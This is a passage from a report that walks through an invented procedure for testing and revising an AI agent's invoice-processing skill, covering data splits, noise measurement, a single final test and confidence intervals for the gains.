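The following procedure uses the invoice skill from the start of the report, and its results are invented. A developer has a model's draft of the skill and 80 past invoice jobs with known totals.

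1. **Define success.** The verifier should read the workbook as its users will, recalculating formulas first if they will open it in Excel. The task prompt should state any required file format.

2. **Divide the jobs.** The developer uses 20 jobs for training, 20 for validation and 40 for the final test. All invoices from one supplier go into the same set, because a skill that memorised a supplier's layout could otherwise look general.

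3. **Check the facts.** Each claim about a file or tool gets a quick trial. To check the advice about formulas, the developer submits one workbook with formulas and one with numbers. Expected totals and job-specific file names come out of the draft.

4. **Measure luck.** The agent uses the unchanged draft on the validation jobs six times over, with three runs per job each time. It passes 27, 29, 25, 30, 28 and 26 of 60 runs. If the first score were the starting point and the others were new versions, the best "improvement" would be 5 points. One such trial is a rough guide, so the developer treats any gain below about 10 points as unproven.

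5. **Revise.** A model sees successful and failed training runs and proposes up to five versions. It can delete rules as well as add them, but it can't change lines that an expert has confirmed. The best version passes 36 of 60 validation runs, 15 points more than the draft's first score, and goes forward to the test.

6. **Test once.** The agent attempts the 40 test jobs four times each under three conditions, in random order. All runs count, including those where it never opens the skill. It passes 64 of 160 runs without a skill (40%), 72 with the draft (45%) and 88 with the revised skill (55%).

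7. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Treating the runs as independent, the revised skill's gain of 15 points has a 95% interval of about 4 to 26. The draft's gain of 5 points has an interval of about −6 to 16, so the draft may be useless. To judge how the skill will do on new jobs, the developer also calculates the gain for each job and checks how much it varies across the 40.

8. **Decide where to use it.** If the revised skill uses 20% more tokens, the developer has to decide whether 15 more completed jobs in every hundred are worth the cost. A team that uses another model or harness should repeat the final test with new jobs, and so should the developer after a major model update.
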